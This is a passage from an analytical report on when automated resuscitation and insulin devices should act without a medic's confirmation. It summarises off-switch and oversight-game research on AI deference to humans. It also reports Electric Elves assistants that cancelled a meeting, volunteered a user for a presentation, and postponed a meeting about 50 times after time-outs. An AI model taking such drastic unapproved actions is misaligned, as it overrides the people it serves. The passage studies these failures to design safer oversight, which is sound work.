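So far the rule has assumed that the device's decision stays equally good throughout the wait, but more data may improve it. The rule then becomes h × (Q_H − Q_A) + Q_A′ > W′, where Q_A′ is the improvement per minute. This can justify a short wait even when the medic is dead. For example, a sudden drop in pressure could come from a loose sensor, and another half-minute of readings may show whether it did. Horvitz and Rutledge built a system, Protos, that used a similar principle to decide when to stop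 calculating. In one respiratory emergency it calculated for 20 seconds, and when they made delay less harmful, it calculated for 40.

How much these errors matter depends on how the harm grows. In the worked example, where it grows in a straight line, doubling the gap from 0.02 to 0.04 lengthens the time-out for a medic at hand from 6 minutes to 16. Scerri and colleagues also work through a case in which harm grows exponentially. In that case, doubling the gap or the reply rate lengthens any time-out above zero by exactly the time the harm per minute takes to double. If that were five minutes, a designer who misjudged the gap by a factor of two would misjudge the time-out by only five minutes. Five minutes is still a long time for a casualty with a torn artery, but a rough calculation is more useful in that case than one might expect from such uncertain inputs.

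### The off-switch game

The strongest formal argument for waiting comes from research on how to keep control of AI systems. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that is unsure whether an action would be good for a person. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. The paper proves that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than either alternative, and is strictly better when the action could be good or bad.

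In the proof, the person allows the action when it would help and stops it when it would harm. Waiting therefore keeps all the good outcomes and replaces all the bad ones with zero, the value of switching off.

Suppose an infusion has an 80% chance of raising a casualty's survival by 5 percentage points and a 20% chance of lowering it by 10. Acting at once raises survival by 4 − 2 = 2 points on average. Waiting for a medic who can tell the two cases apart raises it by the full 4 points. The medic's decision carries information that the pump lacks, and in the game, getting that information has no downside.

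The game assumes that the casualty loses nothing while the robot waits and that the person always answers, but neither assumption holds for a pump in the field, so waiting can be worse than acting at once. If the medic answers only 42% of the time, like the intensive care nurses, and the pump treats silence as refusal, waiting is worth 42% of 4 points, or about 1.7, before subtracting any harm from the delay. Acting at once is worth 2. If the pump instead acts when the window closes without a reply, waiting is worth about 2.8 points, minus the harm from the delay. The window is then worth having only if that harm is below about 0.8 points.

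The assumption that fails is that the medic is available to respond. A medic who ignores a pump to finish a tourniquet may still be rational, making the best possible decision for the two casualties together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do examine people who make mistakes, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. They also show that if the person's choice is unrelated to whether the action is good, waiting is never better than the better of the other two options. This result applies when a medic is silent because they have not heard the alert.

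Later versions of the game no longer assume that asking the person has no downside. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add a penalty for communication, so a robot that is already certain what the person wants has no reason to defer, even to a rational person. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the person responds one round after the request, and this delay raises the threshold at which asking is worthwhile.

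Because people cannot monitor every decision, Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model an agent that chooses whether to act or ask and a person who chooses whether to trust or oversee it. If the agent asks and the person trusts it, the proposed action goes ahead, as it would under an act-unless-vetoed default. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions on the two parties' rewards, an agent that gains by acting more independently cannot make the person worse off. One condition is that asking is a burden, which is plausible for a medic. But the proof assumes that a designer has set the rewards correctly, and to do that for a pump, the designer would need to know the same harms and qualities that the stopping rule requires.

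Waiting for a medic's decision may not be the best policy, even if the medic always answers immediately. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system the computer runs. The software assistant can detect only which version its deletion code suits. Even though the person is rational, always waiting for their decision is not the best policy, because neither has both pieces of information. Similarly, a medic who hasn't seen how fast a pump is running might stop a correct infusion because the casualty looks well.

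The off-switch game supports a stop button that keeps working during the infusion better than it supports an unlimited wait, because a veto is informative whenever it comes. Scerri and colleagues left reversible actions to future work, and *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) still lists reversibility and human availability among the factors such models must account for.

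If a medic who replies after the pump has started can still undo half the damage from a wrong decision, waiting prevents only the other half. A rough correction is therefore to halve the gap in the stopping rule, from 0.02 to 0.01, which cuts the best time-out for a medic at hand from six minutes to one. An irreversible treatment, such as a sedative injection, would keep the six-minute time-out if the other numbers were the same.

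## What a device does when nobody answers

The calculated time-out sets how long a device waits for the medic. The calculation assumed that the device would then carry out the treatment it had proposed, but a designer can choose a smaller or quite different action. That choice may matter more than making the time-out a few minutes longer or shorter.

### The possible time-out actions

Suppose the pump on the casualty with the abdominal wound has announced a transfusion and nobody has replied. It has five options.

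| Time-out action | What happens | Main risk for a bleeding casualty |
|---|---|---|
| Give a limited treatment | The pump infuses a small, fixed amount and stops | Too little for a torn artery, or enough to restart bleeding that had stopped |
| Hold the current setting | A running infusion continues at the same rate | The rate suits an earlier blood pressure, and the bag may run out |
| Stop | The pump switches off | Blood loss goes untreated |
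| Alert someone else | The alert goes to another medic, or to a doctor by radio | The casualty waits again, for someone who knows less about the case |
| Keep waiting | The pump repeats the alert | The casualty may die with blood attached |

If the pump has not started, holding, stopping and waiting all leave the casualty without an infusion. They differ only once the pump is running. For instance, stopping a drug that supports blood pressure can let the pressure fall within minutes, so holding the rate is probably safer for a while.

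Of the options, only alerting someone else can bring a person's judgement back, and a device can do this alongside any of the others. Each medic may then assume the other has gone to the casualty, so both need to see whether anyone has accepted the alert. A device should wait indefinitely when its treatment would be worse than no treatment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such devices. Its nonbinding guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), recommends safe fallback modes. However, it defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters after detecting a fault, and a medic's failure to respond is not a fault in the device.

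### An insulin pump that stops by itself

Insulin pumps offer some of the best clinical evidence on a time-out action. People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the cells. A pump gives them a small basal dose all day, and they add larger doses at meals. Too much insulin lowers glucose and can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death, while too little lets glucose rise and can eventually cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. A glucose sensor can sound an alarm, but *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* (Vettoretti and Facchinetti, 2019) notes that people often sleep through it.

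In 2009, Medtronic began selling outside the United States a pump that stops insulin delivery when glucose falls to a threshold the user has set. According to Innolitics' *MINIMED 530G INSULIN PUMP* (2015), a copy of the FDA's safety summary for the later American model, an alarm and siren sound, and what happens next depends on the user.

| User's response | What the pump does | When it can next suspend insulin |
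|---|---|---|
| None | Stops insulin for two hours, then gives the basal dose | After four hours of delivery, even if glucose is still low |
| Accepts the suspension | Stops insulin for two hours, then gives the basal dose | After 5 to 60 minutes, depending on the user's settings |
| Cancels the suspension | Continues the basal dose | After 5 to 60 minutes, depending on the user's settings |

The user can also restart insulin at any time during the two hours.

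The pump can therefore withhold less insulin when the user doesn't respond than when the user keeps accepting suspensions. A user who keeps accepting could go almost without basal insulin for as long as the sensor reads low, with only five minutes of delivery between suspensions. A user who never responds loses at most two hours of basal insulin in every six, or eight hours a day. Vettoretti and Facchinetti explain that the compulsory four hours of delivery are meant to prevent ketoacidosis. They also protect a user who isn't awake to notice that the sensor is wrong.

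### The ASPIRE In-Home trial

Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, tested this feature in 247 people aged 16 to 70 who had repeated low glucose at night. For three months, 121 of them used a pump that could suspend insulin on its own, and 126 used a pump with the same sensor but had to suspend insulin themselves. The trial comes close to comparing a device that acts unless vetoed with one that leaves the action to a person.

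Patients averaged 1.5 night-time lows a week with automatic suspension and 2.2 without it, where a low was a reading of 65 mg/dL or less for more than 20 minutes. With suspension, a measure combining the depth and length of each low was 37.5% smaller. Long-term glucose control hardly changed, and the change in glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average glucose over about three months, differed by only 0.05 percentage points between the two groups.

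All four severe lows, which caused a coma or seizure or needed medical help, happened in the control group. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because all four would fall in that group about 7% of the time even if the feature had no effect.

Bergenstal and colleagues also followed glucose after 1,438 night-time suspensions that ran for the full two hours.

| Sensor glucose | When insulin resumed | Two hours later |
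|---|---|---|
| Mean | 92.6 mg/dL | 168.8 mg/dL |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 33.1% | 3.9% |
| 70 to 200 mg/dL | 64.8% | 70.2% |
| Above 200 mg/dL | 2.2% | 26.0% |

A third of the readings were still low after two hours without insulin, so suspension works slowly. Two hours later, a quarter were well above the usual target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, which is a drawback of stopping insulin. Some patients may have eaten in the meantime, and the researchers could not tell who had.

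A full two-hour suspension could follow an accepted alarm as well as an unanswered one, so these figures don't measure only unanswered alarms either. Most users seem to have stepped in, since only 19.6% of night-time suspensions lasted two hours and 43.1% lasted less than five minutes.

The FDA was less satisfied than the researchers. According to its summary in Innolitics, the trial did not show that the feature leaves glucose control unharmed, because glucose tended to run higher in the suspension group and ketones, an early warning of ketoacidosis, were more common. The difference in ketones was small, however, and nobody in either group developed ketoacidosis. When patients tested their blood for ketones because their glucose was high, 8.8% of results in the suspension group and 7.0% in the control group were raised. The FDA's other objection is harder to answer. Medtronic, which paid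 for the trial, had mostly measured low sensor readings, and these are not the same as clinical episodes of hypoglycaemia.

### Why the design works, and how much of it transfers

The insulin pump can suspend delivery without detecting whether its user is asleep, unconscious or out of earshot, because a short suspension that ends automatically is tolerable in all three cases. High glucose also does harm more slowly than low glucose. An unnecessary suspension usually raises glucose for a few hours, but failing to suspend delivery when it is needed can be fatal. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, a review, reports that lows lasting two to four hours may lead to seizures, while studies of temporary suspension had found only mild rebounds in glucose.

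A designer of casualty care devices can copy the time limit and the automatic ending fairly easily, but working out which harm develops more slowly takes more thought because it depends on the treatment and the wound.

Too much sedative can stop an unattended casualty's breathing within minutes, whereas too little leaves the casualty awake and in pain. Stopping the sedative is therefore usually the better time-out action, unless the casualty is on a ventilator and would wake up fighting it. A transfusion can restart little bleeding from a leg wound under a working tourniquet, so giving a modest amount of blood risks slower harm than giving none. With an abdominal wound, both too much blood and too little can do harm quickly, and no time-out action is as safe as withholding insulin for two hours. The pump cannot detect the type of wound, so the medic would have to enter it when attaching the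 device.

The two devices also differ in what they return to afterwards. The insulin pump goes back to a basal dose that the user and a doctor worked out over months, and that will still be roughly right tomorrow. A resuscitation controller that goes back to the last rate a medic confirmed may be using a rate from before the casualty lost another litre of blood.

The action a device takes when nobody answers is only partial treatment. The British guideline *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital* warns that suspending an insulin pump works too slowly to treat low blood sugar, and that the patient needs sugar. Similarly, a limited infusion sustains a bleeding casualty for a time, but someone still has to stop the bleeding.

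The design's main weakness is its vulnerability to a faulty sensor. Vettoretti and Facchinetti describe an analysis of 24 patients that found 14 occasions when the pump suspended insulin for two hours more than once in a night. The next morning, the sensor readings averaged 112 mg/dL, but a blood test showed 239. The investigators blamed calibration errors. Each suspension stayed within its limit, but together they withheld insulin for longer than anyone intended. A casualty's pump therefore needs a cap on the total it gives without a human decision, as well as on each dose. The size of both caps depends on the dose limits used in resuscitation.

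### What newer pumps do

Later pumps act earlier and rely less on a fixed clock. Medtronic's MiniMed 640G, on sale outside the United States from 2015, suspends insulin when its software predicts low glucose within 30 minutes. It restarts delivery after at least half an hour, once glucose is recovering. In data uploaded by users, the pump ended 55% of suspensions by itself and users ended 34%. With the older design, about half of all suspensions lasted five minutes or less, mostly because users cut them short. Vettoretti and Facchinetti take this as a sign that two hours was often too long. The 640G still limits a suspension to two hours, followed by four hours of delivery.

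A limited infusion for a casualty could work the same way, ending when the blood pressure reaches its target or the infusion reaches its limit.

Current pumps do much more on their own. The first commercial hybrid closed-loop system, the MiniMed 670G, appeared in 2016, according to *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*. Such systems adjust the basal dose continuously, though users still have to enter their meals. The later 780G also gives extra insulin by itself when glucose is above 120 mg/dL and the basal dose is already at its maximum, according to *Automated insulin delivery (AID) systems, physical activity and sports*, a German and Austrian guideline. An extra dose can cause low blood glucose, so these pumps no longer err only towards the slower harm and depend instead on a good sensor.

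If the MiniMed 780G insulin pump has no usable sensor readings, it gives a basal dose based on past delivery. According to MiniMed's support page *Returning to SmartGuard feature*, automatic control can end after four hours of this and resumes once the user enters a blood glucose reading. A resuscitation controller that loses its blood pressure signal could similarly hold a cautious rate for a limited time, then require a manual reading. The limit would have to be minutes, because blood pressure changes faster than glucose.

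### Five minutes of silence in an office

The Electric Elves show what happens when a time-out action lacks these limits. In the first version, each assistant learned from its user's past choices which decisions to make itself and which to pass to the user. When it passed one on, it waited indefinitely for an answer, so colleagues who had arrived for a meeting had to wait too. Scerri and colleagues then added the five-minute limit.

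The time-out worked better at first, but then one assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not answered in time. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. It had generalised from too few examples, and it acted on its wrong guess when the time-out expired.

The problem was the assistant's choice of action more than the five-minute wait. It had learned nothing about its user's plans from the silence, yet it took the most drastic step available. A cancelled meeting stays cancelled until someone reschedules it, and by the time the user notices, the others have made new plans. The insulin pump acts with even less delay, but its action is small and temporary.

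A third failure shows that small steps aren't necessarily safe. One assistant postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. Each delay followed the rule it had learned, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else, who were put off for about four hours in total. A pump that gave 50 millilitres of fluid every five minutes while waiting for a medic would make the same mistake. Each dose is trivial, but after an hour the casualty has received 600 millilitres that nobody decided to give.

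Scerri and colleagues let an assistant postpone a meeting to buy time, but made it plan the whole sequence of steps in advance, because one postponement of an hour is better than twelve of five minutes. After the delay, the assistant can return the decision to the user, who may be free by then.

Some steps can give the casualty more time at almost no risk. The pump can recheck the blood pressure, warm the blood and fill the line. It can also sound a louder alert or play a spoken instruction telling any soldier nearby to press on the wound. That instruction could do more good than the infusion, and following it doesn't require a medic. A small amount of saline comes later, because it raises the blood pressure and dilutes the remaining blood. The pump would give blood without approval only if these steps had failed and the casualty was still getting worse.

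### Telling an absent medic from a slow one

The right time-out depends on whether the medic is absent or merely slow to answer, which can be hard for a device to detect. Scerri and colleagues' assistants had the same problem. They could track some users by GPS, but when an assistant emailed a request, it could not always detect whether the user had read it.

Three kinds of signal could help, and each can mislead.

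| Signal | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A radio tag on the medic is out of range | The medic has left | The medic dropped the tag, or is in range but unconscious |
| The medic has not pressed a button on any device recently | The medic may be absent | A medic tying a tourniquet presses nothing for minutes |
| The link to the medic's wrist display is down | The medic cannot receive the alert | Jamming or a flat battery, with the medic a few metres away |

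A recent button press is the most reliable of these signals, since it shows that the medic is alive, nearby and working. The lack of a recent press is much less informative.

A device can better estimate whether the medic is absent by combining signals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the medic is absent in 20% of the cases where an alert goes unanswered. The link is down in 90% of those cases, and in 10% of the cases where the medic is present. A lost link raises the chance of absence to 69%. If the medic has also pressed nothing for five minutes, which happens in 40% of the cases where the medic is present, the chance rises to 85%. This assumes that the signals fail independently.

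If a device is correct 85% of the time when it treats a medic as absent, the medic is still there in roughly one case in seven. That error rate may be acceptable for starting a small infusion, but hardly for using the last bag of blood.

A simpler method is to check whether the medic is present separately from whether they approve. A medic with full hands can't judge a transfusion but can probably tap a wristband against a knee. The tap would show only that someone is present and has received the alert, so the device could extend the veto window, within a limit set by the casualty's condition. Some insulin pumps use a similar idea in an optional setting that stops all delivery if the user has not pressed a button for a set number of hours.

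### Permission before leaving

A medic who knows they are about to leave can decide beforehand what the device should do if nobody answers. The insulin pump already works like this to some extent. Its users decide whether to turn on the automatic insulin shutoff, and they choose its threshold, between 60 and 90 mg/dL on the American model. When the pump stops insulin overnight, it is following a decision the user made while awake. In one analysis of uploaded data, 70% of users always had the feature on and 11% never did, so people do treat it as a choice.

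An advance authorisation for a casualty might be: "If mean arterial pressure stays below 50 mmHg for two minutes, give one unit of blood, once, within the next half hour." The figures are only illustrative. The authorisation specifies a trigger, a treatment, a limit and an expiry time. Without the limit, the pump could empty every bag, and without the expiry time, it could act on the medic's judgement when the casualty's condition may have changed completely.

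Medics should also be able to forbid specific actions. Scerri and colleagues found that users sometimes wanted to override their assistants' reasoning, and added constraints that let a user forbid or require an action. A medic might similarly forbid the device from giving the last unit of blood, or from giving any sedative while nobody is watching the casualty's breathing.

A medic leaving in a hurry won't fill in a form. When the medic's tag starts to move away, the device should therefore offer a ready-made authorisation that the medic can accept with one press. Modest evidence supports suggesting the change of mode instead of making it automatically. In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003), 40 novices performed a simulated air traffic control task. During automated periods, they did better when the computer had suggested the automation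 than when it had imposed it. The result may not hold for medics, because the participants were not treating anyone and did not have to walk away from the task.

Advance authorisation cannot cover cases where the medic is shot or called away suddenly. In those cases, the device still needs a time-out action that is acceptable without permission, and that action should be more cautious than one the medic could have authorised.

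### When recommendations and vetoes lapse

A recommendation goes out of date as the casualty's condition changes. If a pump proposes 100 millilitres a minute and the medic presses confirm ten minutes later, after the blood pressure has recovered, the medic approves a dose that the software would no longer recommend. A recommendation should lapse as soon as the current measurements would produce a clearly different one, and in any case after a few minutes. The new proposal then replaces it on the screen. The device should also ignore a press in the first second or so after the change, because the medic was probably answering the old proposal.

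Vetoes are hard to design because they need a rule for when they expire. When a user cancels an insulin pump's suspension, the cancellation lasts for a user-selected 5 to 60 minutes, and the alarm returns only if glucose is still low. At the 5-minute setting, four pumps on four casualties could produce 48 alerts an hour, more than any medic could handle. A veto that lasts until the casualty gets clearly worse would avoid most of these alerts.

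A veto should not always lapse when the casualty's blood pressure falls. If the medic is saving the blood for someone else, the veto should stay until the medic lifts it, however far the pressure falls, because the device has no data on the other casualty. Separate "not now" and "no" buttons would capture most of this difference, with only "not now" lapsing on its own.

The worst case is when a medic says no and then can't be reached as the casualty deteriorates. An explicit refusal is much better evidence than silence, so the device should not overrule it just because nobody answers the next alert. But the medic refused before the casualty got worse. A reasonable compromise is for the device to alert someone else, show them the refusal and its time, and meanwhile take only steps that have almost no downside.

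The device should limit how often it repeats a request, because a medic who heard the alert and is finishing a tourniquet learns nothing from the fifth repetition. After one or two repeats, it should wait for a reason to try again, such as a worse measurement or a sign that the medic is free. An alert that returns because something has changed should also sound different from a repeat.

### What a returning medic must know

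People with diabetes sometimes eat sugar to treat low blood sugar while their insulin pump is still withholding insulin for the same reason, though either response alone might have been fine. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, an Italian position statement, describes how glucose then rebounds too high.

A medic who comes back to a pale casualty with low blood pressure can easily do the same. The pump gave a unit of blood four minutes ago and the pressure has not yet responded, so the medic hangs another by hand. With painkillers and sedatives the second dose could stop the casualty's breathing. The device therefore has to show what it has done before the medic does anything else, in roughly this order:

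- what is running now, and when it will stop or change
- what the device has given since the last human decision, how much and when
- what it will do next if the medic does nothing
- which alerts went unanswered, and which authorisations or vetoes still apply

The order matters because the medic may read only the top line. A different medic may come back, so the record has to stay on the casualty's device as well as on the first medic's wrist.

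Disconnecting the device needs its own warning. Under the British hospital guideline, staff remove the insulin pump if a patient is unconscious and glucose stays low, but they must restart insulin in some form once glucose is normal, or ketoacidosis can follow. A medic who unplugs a resuscitation controller to move a casualty likewise stops every treatment it was giving, including any drug supporting blood pressure. The screen should list those treatments before the medic disconnects the device, and the device should keep sounding an alert until someone confirms that they have taken over.

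## Automated fluid and drug resuscitation

Judging how much a pump may safely give on its own requires knowing how its controller chooses a dose and how such controllers have performed when researchers let them run the pump. In each cycle, the controller calculates the error, which is the difference between the measured blood pressure and the target. It converts the error into an infusion rate within fixed limits and runs the pump at that rate until the next measurement.

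### A control rule with numbers

The US Army Institute of Surgical Research has developed an adaptive resuscitation controller, ARC, whose early version uses a fairly simple rule. Snider, Vega and colleagues (2022), in *Supervisory Algorithm for Autonomous Hemodynamic Management Systems*, give it as:

infusion rate = minimum rate + (maximum rate − minimum rate) × volume error

The volume error is the share of the needed fluid that the casualty still lacks. ARC cannot measure this error, so it estimates it from blood pressure using curves from earlier animal experiments.

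Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limits are 20 and 200 millilitres a minute and the target is a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg. At 45 mmHg the software estimates an error of 40%, so the pump runs at 20 + 180 × 0.4, or 92 millilitres a minute. At 55 mmHg the error is 20% and the rate is 56 millilitres a minute. The pump runs near its minimum rate when the pressure is close to the target.

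ARC also checks whether the casualty responds as the curves predict. If the pressure takes one and a half times as long to rise as predicted, ARC multiplies the rate by 1.5. If it takes twice as long, ARC treats this as possible bleeding and runs the pump at its maximum, which was 1,200 millilitres a minute in the bench tests. A simulated bleed of 360 millilitres a minute kept ARC in this mode for almost the whole test, while one of 120 rarely triggered the mode.

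ARC's rule of giving more fluid when fluid doesn't work is a treatment decision. The extra fluid may keep a casualty with a torn artery alive, or it may keep a wound open that would otherwise have clotted. A medic who sets a target of 65 mmHg and leaves has approved this rule too, probably without knowing it.

### The two modes compared in people

*Closed-loop- and decision-assist-guided fluid therapy of human hemorrhage* (Hundeshagen et al., 2017) is the most direct comparison of closed loop and decision assist in people. Hundeshagen and colleagues bled seven healthy volunteers in a laboratory on three visits and replaced the loss in a different way each time, in random order. On one visit, the volunteers received a fixed amount of fluid calculated by formula. On the other two, an algorithm calculated the fluid needed to reach a target blood pressure. Staff carried out its recommendations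 on one of these visits, and the system gave the fluid automatically on the other.

| | Fixed bolus | Decision assist | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid given, mL per kg | 30 | 5.6 ± 3 | 4.2 ± 2 |
| The same for an 80 kg person | 2,400 mL | About 450 mL | About 340 mL |
| Change in fluid outside the blood vessels, mL per kg | +17 ± 4 | +3 ± 1 | −0.3 ± 0.3 |

All three methods reached the target within 60 minutes. The fixed bolus performed worst, despite using at least five times as much fluid. With the bolus, mean arterial pressure at first fell by another 10 mmHg and averaged 57 mmHg at 20 minutes, compared with 69 mmHg under closed loop. The bolus also diluted the blood, lowering its haemoglobin concentration.

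The two algorithm-guided methods differed much less from each other. The gap of 1.4 millilitres per kilogram, about 110 millilitres for an 80 kg person, was smaller than the spread within either method. Seven volunteers are too few to rule out a moderate difference, but the experiment gives no reason to think that requiring a quick confirmation makes the treatment much worse.

Staff were in the room throughout, with one volunteer to look after and nothing more urgent to do, so the study did not test what happens when confirmation is late or never comes. If the staff had left, the volunteer on decision assist would have received no fluid, while the closed loop would have kept running. The near-tie is therefore expected when a medic is at hand, but it is very little evidence of how the two modes compare when the medic is busy or dead.

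An experiment on rats gives a better idea of the work involved. Libert, Chenegros and colleagues (2018), in *Performance of closed-loop resuscitation of haemorrhagic shock*, compared closed-loop control with an intensive care doctor who had no other task. With fluid alone, the doctor had to intervene about 30 times in an hour to hold one rat's systolic pressure near its target. The pressure was in the target range for 77% of the time, compared with 81% for the better of two closed-loop algorithms and 65% for the other, and these differences could be due to chance. (Three rats in the doctor's group died early, and the researchers left them out of the comparison, which if anything flatters the doctor.)

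If a casualty needed as many adjustments as a rat, a medic with four decision-assist pumps would have to confirm something every 30 seconds.

Even people caring for a single patient tend to start fluids late. Rinehart, Alexander and colleagues (2011), in *Fluid resuscitation based on dynamic predictors of fluid responsiveness*, asked 20 anaesthetists to manage a simulated patient who lost two litres of blood in 20 minutes. A week later the anaesthetists repeated the case while a closed loop secretly gave the fluids and the simulator ignored their fluid orders. The closed loop intervened significantly earlier. *Evaluation of a novel closed-loop fluid-administration system based on dynamic predictors* describes the same pattern in a simulated bleed, where the closed loop also gave more fluid in total and kept the heart's output higher. More fluid is an advantage only if it doesn't restart the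 bleeding, and a simulator may not model that risk.

### Pigs treated by ARC

Animal experiments come closer to unattended operation. In *In vivo evaluation of an adaptive resuscitation controller* (2024), Snider, Vega and colleagues tested a later version of ARC on anaesthetised pigs weighing about 40 kg. Three of the 15 pigs died while the researchers were bleeding them, before ARC had started. In the other 12, the researchers lowered the mean pressure to 35 mmHg and held it there, usually until blood tests showed shock. ARC then used whole blood to raise the pressure to the target of 65 mmHg, which took two minutes on average, and crystalloid to keep it there for two hours.

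The team then bled the pigs again and let ARC use only crystalloid. ARC reached the target in about four minutes, and the average infusion rate over the whole period rose from 30 to 52 millilitres a minute. At that rate, an animal half the weight of a soldier would receive more than six litres in two hours.

With whole blood, ARC overshot the target by 14% on average, reaching about 74 mmHg. Snider and colleagues consider this much less of a concern in trauma than too low a pressure. Yet it would have been a failure on the same laboratory's test rig, which imitates a burst clot when pressure goes 5% over the target. The pig experiment can't show whether the overshoot would worsen uncontrolled bleeding, because the researchers bled the pigs through a tube and stopped the bleeding before ARC began.

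The experiment was also not fully unattended, because an operator changed the fluids by hand. The protocol limited central venous pressure, which rises when the heart receives more fluid than it can pump on, to 15 mmHg. It required a lower target when a pig exceeded that limit, as two pigs did during the second resuscitation. ARC had no such rule and would have kept infusing. One pig's heart failed while ARC was giving crystalloid at a high rate.

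### ReFit on the road and in the air

ReFit, an algorithm from researchers at the University of Pittsburgh, controls the infusion of blood, calcium, crystalloid and norepinephrine, a vasopressor that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. In *Autonomous precision resuscitation during ground and air transport*, Pinsky, Gomez and colleagues (2024) describe cutting the livers of 15 pigs and treating 12 of them with ReFit, eight in the laboratory and four partly in helicopters or an ambulance.

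Each 15-minute ReFit cycle consists of five minutes of treatment, five of waiting and five of reassessment. ReFit starts with 250 millilitres of whole blood and then calcium, and repeats the blood if the mean pressure is still below 60 mmHg or the heart rate above 110. After that it gives crystalloid in doses of 5, 8 or 10 millilitres per kilogram, depending on how much the pulse pressure varies with each breath, a sign of whether more fluid would help. If the variation is below 10%, it gives no crystalloid. It raises norepinephrine in small steps up to a fixed maximum.

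All 12 treated pigs survived for the planned three hours, and the safety officers on board never had to intervene. Two of the three untreated pigs died within an hour. But the comparison exaggerates ReFit's benefit, because the researchers packed the livers of the treated pigs with surgical pads and closed their abdomens, and did neither for the untreated pigs. The packing may have saved some of the survivors. The pigs were also on ventilators, which the breathing measurement requires, but most casualties in the field are not ventilated.

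Transport exposed a fault that laboratory testing might have missed. As the team moved one pig out of the ambulance, the cable carrying its blood pressure signal came loose. ReFit had no disconnection alarm, and nobody noticed for 10 minutes. Restarting took another 15 minutes. Norepinephrine continued at its last rate throughout, and when the signal came back, the pig's blood pressure was above the target. The algorithm then reduced the drug, and the pig came to no apparent harm.

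ReFit's rule for switching from blood to crystalloid was reasonable, but it worked poorly for another pig. The pig did so well after its first unit of blood that ReFit moved on to the crystalloid stage. When the pig needed treatment again 45 minutes later, ReFit gave it only crystalloid, although it had never had its second unit of blood. A medic who was watching might well have chosen blood.

### Aggressive and conservative tuning

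In *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration*, Lopez, Marrero Bermudez and colleagues (2026) built aggressive and conservative versions of five vasopressor controllers. They tested all ten on a rig that simulated a slow bleed of 10 millilitres a minute, with starting pressures of 35, 45 or 55 mmHg and a target of 65 mmHg.

The three best controllers overall were all conservative. An aggressive controller that used step changes in dose did very well starting from 35 mmHg, overshooting the target by less than 1%. But it overshot by 11% from 45 mmHg and by 21% from 55 mmHg, which took the pressure to about 79 mmHg. A controller can also be too conservative. One failed to reach the target from 35 mmHg in half an hour.

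The best design's conservative version was less than a minute slower than its aggressive version. Starting from 35 mmHg, the conservative version came within 10% of the target in 3.9 minutes and the aggressive version in 3.0. A busy medic may take several minutes to confirm a recommendation. A designer worried about commission errors could therefore choose a conservative controller that acts unless vetoed, and it could still treat the casualty sooner than a faster controller that waits for permission.

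The ranking depends partly on how Lopez and colleagues scored overshoot, stability and speed, although doubling or halving the weight of each changed almost nothing. More seriously, they ran each test only once, and the rig simulates only the effect of norepinephrine on blood pressure, so it can't show whether blood is still reaching the organs.

### What the 2026 prototypes do by default

Teams presenting at the Military Health System Research Symposium in August 2026 have mostly stopped making their devices wait for confirmation. *Precision Automated Critical Care Management (PACC-MAN)* (Johnson, 2026) describes a system that, from 2015 to 2018, recommended a bolus and waited for a person to press the button, which made human reaction time the bottleneck in every cycle. Since 2018, the system has adjusted treatment within set limits, and the medic steps in only when they disagree.

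| Prototype | Default | Safeguard or fallback |
|---|---|---|
| PACC-MAN, University of Utah and partners | Acts | One-tap override from any screen, and a timed log of every action |
| CRUISE, University of Pittsburgh | Acts | Gives fluid and vasopressor if the pressure signal disappears |
| Johns Hopkins University system | Acts, in three-minute cycles | Switches to an alarm mode if the casualty gets worse |

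*A Closed Loop Resuscitation System Driven by Non-invasive Parameters Restores Perfusion* (Poropatich, 2026) presents CRUISE. *Expert Care, No Expert Needed* (Ahmed) presents the Johns Hopkins system and compares six pigs under automatic control with six that experts treated.

Johnson calls the newer PACC-MAN default "management by exception", but its sequence of sensing, deciding, acting and supervising has no pause between deciding and acting, so the medic can override a treatment only once it has started. This is closer to level 7 on Sheridan's scale than to level 6, which has a veto window, though the difference may not matter much for a slow infusion.

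PACC-MAN has been tested in more than 200 large-animal experiments, where its results matched those of surgeons at the bedside. An improved version needed 37.5 millilitres of crystalloid per kilogram, compared with 67.5 for an earlier one. These results support the algorithm but do not show whether a medic under fire would notice a mistake in time to tap the override. Vliet, Fisher and colleagues come closer to that question in *Evaluation of Remote Telemedicine Support and Physiological Closed Loop Control*, which studies closed-loop fluid control and remote medical advice in simulated evacuations. The CRUISE team planned to have a protocol for its own usability study by November 2026.

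### How acting by default can harm, and what would limit it

Raising blood pressure too early can restart bleeding. A low target reduces this risk, but the pump also needs a limit on how fast it approaches the target. In Libert and colleagues' rat study, the closed-loop systems could give at most 4 millilitres of fluid per kilogram per minute below a systolic pressure of 70 mmHg and 2.5 above it, partly to avoid dislodging clots. A device for people would need different figures but could also use a lower limit at higher pressure.

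ARC's jump to the maximum rate needs its own limit. The pump could give one fixed volume at full speed, say 250 millilitres, then return to its previous rate and call for help. This limit may be fatal for a casualty with a torn artery, but more fluid would keep them alive only a few minutes longer, and someone has to close the artery in any case.

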